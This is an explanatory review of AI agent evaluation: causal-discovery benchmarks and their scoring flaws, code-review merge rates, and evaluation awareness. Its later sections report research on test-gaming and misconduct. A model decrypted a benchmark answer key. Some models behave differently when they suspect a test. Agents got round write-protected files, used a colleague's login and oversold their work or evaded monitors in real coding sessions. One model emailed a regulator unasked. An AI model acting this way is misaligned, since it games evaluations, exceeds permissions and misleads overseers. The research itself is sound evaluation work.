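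PC's 11-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 in F1 is statistically significant (p = 0.025), and so is its lead in Hamming distance. PC draws fewer wrong arrows, while the language models tend to add arrows on weak evidence. Sonnet 4.6 beat PC on the two levels with the least data, where statistical tests are least reliable. Sonnet scored 31.7% overall with interventions and 36.1% in a separate condition without them, so it wasn't making good use of its experiments.

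The comparison favours the PC algorithm in two ways. The systems satisfy the assumptions that PC relies on. The language models also had no tool for writing code, with which they could have run PC themselves, so they had to read a table of numbers directly or call individual statistical tests.

### Random graphs and the efficiency score

GPT-5.4's F1 of 22.9% is slightly below the 23.6% that random graphs score. The random baseline uses only the number of variables. It puts the variables in a random order, so any given pair is the right way round half the time. It then includes, on average, half of the arrows that order allows, so it recovers a true arrow with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

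The random baseline's precision depends on how dense the true graph is. On the easiest level, five of the six pairs of variables are linked, so a random arrow is right with probability 5/6 × 1/2, or 42%. If only one pair were linked, the probability would be 8%. Deb and colleagues found that sparser graphs lower the random baseline's F1 to 16.9%, and they plan to use such graphs in the next version. A graph's F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline for comparison.

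The table's precision figures also seem too high for methods that submit few arrows. By the same calculation, random arrows should be right about 29% of the time over all six levels, but the published precision is 35%. The two figures agree if the benchmark counts a graph with no arrows as perfectly precise. PC sometimes submits few or no arrows, so its precision may be inflated too. F1 is more reliable here because a graph with no arrows has a recall of zero.

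The efficiency score has a more serious flaw. If the smallest sufficient number of interventions is m and the agent uses u, its efficiency is

m / max(u, m).

Suppose a system needs two interventions. An agent that makes four gets a score of 2/4 = 0.5, and an agent that makes two gets 1. An agent that makes none also gets 2/2 = 1, even though it can't have established the remaining directions. Deb and colleagues point out that both models with statistical tools reached 100% because they ran more tests and rarely intervened. A better measure would be the number of previously undecided arrows that the agent gets right per intervention, with a score of zero if it never intervenes on a system that requires intervention.

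### Benchmarks that give agents more help

Graph discovery looks much easier in some other benchmarks because the environment reveals some of what the agent would otherwise have to work out. In *Auto-Discovery-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), first released as Auto-Bench, the agent investigates a network of up to ten molecules. Changing one molecule changes those it influences, and the measurements contain no noise. The agent proposes a graph after each intervention, and the episode ends as soon as the graph is right or after 2N attempts for N molecules.

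Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every ten-molecule network, in about 11 rounds, while GPT-4o solved 15%. These agents never had to decide when they had enough evidence, so the benchmark can't detect the premature stopping that Yang and colleagues observed. Its scoring is also more lenient, since it checks only which molecules can influence which others, directly or indirectly. In the refund example, a graph with the correct arrows X→Z and Z→Y and an unnecessary arrow X→Y would pass. The second agent's theory would still fail, because it implies that requests have no influence on wrong refunds.

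Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could keep track of results. They gave models a complete table of observations and asked only which values had changed from one row to the next. When GPT-4o also had to explain its answer, it got the whole table right 91% of the time with 10 rows, 28% with 15 and never with 20. Older models may therefore have sometimes failed at causal discovery because they lost track of the results.

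*IGDA* (Havrilla, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2025) gives agents even more direct feedback. Each experiment shows whether one variable directly affects another, so the agent doesn't have to interpret any data. It has to choose which pairs to test and predict the rest. The variables keep their real names, so a model can use what it knows about medicine or climate. Llama 3 70B first predicted every arrow in the causal graph and rated its confidence. In each round, it tested the pairs it was least sure about and revised its predictions for neighbouring pairs. This worked better than testing pairs at random on nearly all the real-world graphs.

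To check for memorisation, Havrilla and colleagues used a graph of 29 proteins that was published after the model's training ended, and the method still worked well. The model can't have memorised that graph, though its training data may have included earlier papers about some of the same proteins. Such knowledge is an advantage in real science, but IGDA can't show whether an agent could discover a cause that nobody has written about.

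*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on hidden rules instead of causal graphs: short programs, patterns of letters and an equation from economics. GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten examples, while a statistical method based on Bayes' rule kept improving. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. It did worse when it received the same queries and answers as ready-made data than when it had generated them itself.

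In CausaLab, by contrast, supplied experiments nearly doubled accuracy. But Yang and colleagues supplied better experiments than their agent usually ran, while Geng and colleagues supplied queries that GPT-4o had chosen. The model given those queries also lacked the analysis that GPT-4o had written between them. Both results make sense if agents benefit from good experiments, whoever chooses them, and from interpreting each result before the next one arrives.

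### Results from late-2026 models

The models in these studies are no longer the strongest. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in a simulated A/B test. The agent has to find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. It pays for each row of data, and experimental rows cost more than observational ones. In an experiment, it can set several variables at once.

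The key technique is a controlled experiment, which changes one variable and holds the others fixed. In the refund example, one more cancellation leads to six more wrong refunds, so cancellations look like a direct cause. But with the number of requests held fixed, an extra cancellation doesn't change the number of wrong refunds. Liu and colleagues tested six models on the same 15 systems. Two ran about ten controlled experiments per episode, and the other four ran at most one.

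Agents interpreted good evidence fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when given results from controlled experiments, compared with 9 of 15 when given results from uncontrolled ones. Liu and colleagues trace 94% of errors in linear systems to experiment design rather than to reasoning about the results.

That figure ignores the observational data that agents had bought. All the variables were visible, so a regression on these data could separate direct causes from indirect ones. When the researchers counted an error as a design failure only if such a regression would also have failed, the share of errors blamed on design fell from 94% to 31%. Many agents therefore had enough evidence but didn't analyse it, and in the standard version they had no tool to analyse it with. A budget 125 times as large raised accuracy from 17% to 78%, but four basic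 statistical tools raised it by more.

Statistical tools did not help in Deb and colleagues' benchmark. One likely reason is that recovering a whole causal graph takes many tests whose results have to fit together, whereas a single regression can identify the direct causes of one outcome.

When given a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode. They found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can produce the behaviour but not the capability, because GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without them. But two of the three instructed models did better than the other two models that ran controlled experiments without instructions, which reached 60% and 53%.

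Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, set a harder task. A simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to perform badly. The agent has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a fix. Some controls only relieve the symptoms, and one may improve the reported outcome without improving the real one. To pass, the agent must explain the cause and recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

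| Model | Fixed and explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and all open-weight models | under 4% |

Individual runs vary widely around these averages. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same 54 systems. Across all 12 models, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation. This is the same problem the refund agent had, but here the fix works while the agent's explanation for it is incomplete or wrong.

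The software can grade every experiment as if it were the final recommendation, which let Chen and colleagues see where investigations failed. GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control in isolation in 94% of systems, but ran a working fix in only half. When it didn't run one, it was usually missing the right dose or a second control. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so they could recognise a solution. No model repaired more than 6% of systems with two independent causes.

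The test was difficult partly because the agent saw only its latest result and its own notes at each turn. Giving GPT-6 Astra the full history raised its pass rate from 41% to 56% (p = 0.02), but GPT-6.1 Sol did not benefit.

Simple programs are strong baselines here, as a fixed script was in ALFWorld. In ACED, one program ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. It fixed 51% of the systems, while GPT-6 Astra fixed 53%. Like the agents, it could rarely explain the cause properly. On five of Liu and colleagues' systems, a program that ran regressions on observational data found exactly the right causes in 98.7% of trials. Six language models together did so in 33%, even though they had larger budgets.

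### From small synthetic systems to real science

With synthetic systems, researchers know the true causes and can be sure that no model has seen the systems before. But these systems leave out much of what makes science hard. The agent is given a list of variables, most equations are linear, and interventions work as the agent specifies. Liu and colleagues' benchmark also has no hidden causes. A scientist has to decide what to measure, notice faulty instruments, and suspect causes that nobody has recorded. A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that an agent is ready for a laboratory, and several of the researchers warn against that interpretation.

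Failure is harder to interpret. Auto-Discovery-Bench argues that an agent that can't keep track of evidence in a clean, noise-free setting is likely to do worse in a messy one. This is reasonable for failures to track evidence or to check a theory before stopping. It is less convincing for causal discovery as a whole, because many of the tests remove things that would help. Meaningless variable names prevent an agent from using what it knows, and ACED makes such knowledge unreliable by assigning each control's role at random. Some tests also withhold software that a working scientist would use. Chen and colleagues suggest building systems for ACED in which expert knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer.

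Researchers also disagree about whether an agent needs to recover the true graph. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) scores only predictions for new experiments, since different models of a system can make almost the same predictions. In Murphy's system, a language model proposes equations, and statistical software fits them and chooses the next experiment. For one simulated enzyme reaction, the system found the true law multiplied by three unnecessary factors. This equation's predictions were still accurate enough to pass, but a graph score would have counted the extra variables as mistakes.

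Predictions are a good test of a theory if the new experiments include the kinds of change that matter. The theory that cancellations directly cause wrong refunds predicts correctly when an experiment varies only cancellations, but fails when one sets the number of requests. An evaluator who includes the second kind of experiment can therefore catch the error without scoring the graph. In a real system, nobody knows the true graph, so of the two methods, evaluators can only use predictions. The airline could do this by having the second agent predict the effect of diverting requests to staff, and then diverting them on a few randomly chosen days.

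## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Even if an airline tests its refund agent thoroughly, the results may not hold for real customers. Real customers make different requests from those in the test, people judge the outcome by different standards from the grader's, and the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

If testers know how common each kind of task is in real use, they can correct for a different mix in the test. Suppose an agent handles 95% of easy requests and 60% of difficult ones correctly. It scores 77.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but if 80% of real requests are easy, it will handle 88% of them correctly overall (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%). The correction fails if the test leaves out something important. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a single recurring obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA or a pop-up window, can limit an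 agent's usefulness even as its benchmark scores rise.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

SWE-bench Verified grades code by running tests, but maintainers of real projects also read a change before they merge it (add it to the project). For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and colleagues asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

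As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection does not prove that a change is bad. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' changes that pass those tests. The published figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the models' passing changes, which is 55% of the acceptance rate for human-written changes.

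Reviewers rejected changes for failing to fix the problem, breaking other code, or being poorly written, for example by ignoring the project's standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the problem. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models did.

The models in this comparison had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Reviewers also ignored missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap seemed to widen over time, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the trend shrank by more than half and was not statistically significant.

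### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In 2026 Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 took the answer from material about the benchmark. Most leaks came from papers and blog posts, according to pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of the company's report. But in two runs the model inferred that it might be in an evaluation, identified BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key.

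When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The two runs matter more as evidence that recognising a test can change what an agent does. A customer's question has no answer key to look for, so this way of succeeding would not carry over to real use.

### Mentioning a test and acting on it

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites research by the company Goodfire and UK AISI, which found that newer open-weight models mention this more often and that doing so makes them look safer than they are. But mentioning a test and behaving differently because of it can each happen without the other.

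The agents in *Trilemma* (2026) had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing their task. Those that said they suspected they were being tested deceived others about as often as those that did not. Only 41 of the 140 agents compared said this, so the result rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed that a model can behave differently in tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. They trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when a request looked like an evaluation. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned being tested. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluations, and a smaller model kept a gap of 65.3 points. The experiment suggests that a model's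 not mentioning a test is poor evidence that it is unaware of one. Because the researchers trained the habit into these models, the results don't show how often ordinary models change their behaviour in tests without saying so.

Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in the activations of six open-weight models that separates evaluation prompts from real conversations. Given one random prompt of each kind, the direction in each model's best layer distinguished them correctly more than 70% of the time. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's responses showed even a weak sign of awareness, and the internal measure barely predicted which ones. This measure may partly reflect subject matter, since the evaluation prompts came from an honesty benchmark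 and the others from everyday chats. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six ways of testing for awareness and also finds little correlation between their results.

A model's behaviour may also depend on which kind of test it suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models were more likely to comply with a request when they mentioned a test of their abilities than when they mentioned a test of their safety. This association does not show that the suspicion affected compliance, because a more alarming request could cause both the suspicion of a safety test and the refusal.

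To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that awareness. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness had been improving its behaviour, but suppressing the feature may also have made the model less wary of suspicious requests in general, which would also cause harm in real use. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports that a milder intervention, adding a reasoning tag common in alignment tests, changed the behaviour of the most capable models only slightly.

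### Making tests look more realistic

Testers can also make the test itself harder to recognise. Many use Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another by playing the user and inventing the results of tool calls. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft four versions of each action. A copy of the tested model suggested how to make each version more realistic, and after two rounds of revision a copy chose the best one.

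In one test of realism, the tested model was shown one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit 50% of the time.

| Tested model | Chose the ordinary audit | Chose the revised audit | Concerning behaviour in revised audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
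| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The revisions also changed what happened in the audits, so these changes in behaviour do not isolate the effect of awareness. Harmful requests became subtler and more gradual, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with more of them. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had been drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and could not reach anyone in charge. The revised audits no longer created that situation. A cleaner experiment would keep the request the same and vary only the signs that it is part of a test.

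Even in a realistic environment, a model can recognise a test from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated coding environment and ran it on tasks taken from their own institute's use of Claude Code. No model could reliably distinguish the resulting transcripts from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still judged the transcripts to be more like tests than real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports that awareness depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is. Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion need not invalidate a test if the same task would also make it suspicious in real use.

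None of the four models tested had a confirmed case of sabotage. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reason first, it mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave in use.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 recordings of real coding sessions partway through. An auditor then continued each one for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a situation where the agent might exceed its instructions. When a model judge compared sessions of each type with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and audits invented from scratch 29%.

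Three models went through three situations, for 900 audits in total, and none stated outright that it was being tested. How often they overstepped varied enormously:

| Situation | Overstepping, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| A colleague's login is available when the user's own fails | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions, but the agent could edit files | 6–31% |
| A file the agent needs to change is write-protected | 87–94% |

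Lim and Neo repeated the last test with a written rule against changing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then completely stopped getting round the protection, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13% of runs. These differences between situations, and the effect of this one-sentence rule, are far larger than any difference in realism among the audits.

### Rates in real coding sessions

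Studying real use avoids the problem that agents may recognise when they are being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from Transluce, analysed about 8,600 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the lab's own work. It used a model judge to look for two behaviours. Overselling means making the work sound more complete or certain than it is, as when an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. Monitor evasion means weakening the monitoring or review of the agent's work without the user's permission.

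For each behaviour, the judge decided whether it was present, whether the decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent or apparently malicious) or had significant consequences, such as destructive actions that are hard to reverse. Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from a description and annotated transcripts. The researchers then revised them by hand, with particular attention to false alarms in severe cases.

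| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The headline rate of about 2% therefore applies only to SWE-chat. With both sources combined, each rate is about 1.1%. At such low rates, the judge's errors could matter. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, that would account for about half of each SWE-chat rate. The judge flagged almost none of Transluce's sessions, which suggests that its false-alarm rate was well below 1%, although it may make more mistakes on other people's projects.

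SWE-chat is not a random sample of real use. Lim and Neo describe it as 5,851 sessions from 205 public code repositories, all collected through one company's tool. In the subset they used, about 31% of sessions came from the tool's own repository. The data leaves out companies' private code, programmers who do not use the tool, and agents that do other kinds of work, such as customer service. Different models also worked on different projects, so Zhang warns against using the data to rank the models.

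Field rates and test rates answer different questions. A test usually puts the agent in a difficult situation on purpose, whereas in real use

rate of misbehaviour = how often the situation arises × how often the agent then misbehaves.

If one session in 1,000 involves a write-protected file, an agent that gets round the protection 90% of the time will do so in 0.09% of all sessions. Studies also define behaviours differently. OverclaimBench counted any false claim of a complete review and found one in 36% of runs, while Zhang's 1.8% covers only severe overselling. The difference between these figures is therefore not evidence that agents are more honest outside tests.

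### OpenAI's predictions from past conversations

The most direct way to check a test is to predict behaviour in use and then measure it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI:

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and removed everything after one of the user's messages.
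2. The new model wrote the next response.
3. A model judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, which gave a predicted rate for each.
4. After the release, the same judge measured the actual rates in the new model's conversations.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Kind of misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
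|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

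The paper also compares its method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), and the usual tests did so in 7 (54%). But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, and over all 27 comparable cases the new method was right in 20 (74%) and the usual tests in 16 (59%).

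For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption works well when the rates change little, but it can never predict a change. The researchers had also improved their method and revised their predictions after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at any of the results.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to users' messages from its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so these errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

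The simulated conversations looked like real use. On three measures of awareness, they were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 identified as tests at least 98.9% of those from each traditional type of evaluation and 5.4% of real conversations.

These checked predictions cover single responses in ChatGPT. The data excluded business customers, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on outside systems. To simulate about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, the researchers had another model imitate the tools, giving it access to the original session, a copy of the code and past tool results. GPT-5.4 could barely tell the simulated sessions from real ones. This suggests the simulations are realistic, but it doesn't establish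 how accurately the method predicts what a new agent will do.

Outside researchers can use public conversations instead, but with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An airline would have better data, because it could replay its own customers' messages to a new version of its agent before releasing it.

### Zero failures in 300 runs

Suppose the refund agent never pays the same refund twice in 300 test runs. If the true probability of a double payment is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

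(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A 1% rate would mean 10,000 double payments in a million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. With no failures in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so the airline would need about 3 million clean runs to rule out a rate above one in a million. Repeated runs of the same few tasks provide less evidence because they are not independent samples of what customers do.

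Even OpenAI's much larger samples can miss rare failures. With about 700,000 real responses, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in more than about 29 cases per million, assuming that their audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at all would be about 10%.

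Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by concentrating on situations where a failure is likely. Suppose the agent pays twice only when the payment system is slow to respond, which happens in one conversation in 1,000 according to the airline's records. A set of 300 ordinary runs would probably include no slow payments, so the airline would learn almost nothing from seeing no double payments. If the airline instead makes the payment system slow in all 300 runs and still sees no double payment, the rate in that situation is at most about 1%. Across all conversations, that is at most 0.001%, or 10 in a million. This limit covers only double payments with that cause, and it holds only if the agent behaves the same way when a real payment is slow.
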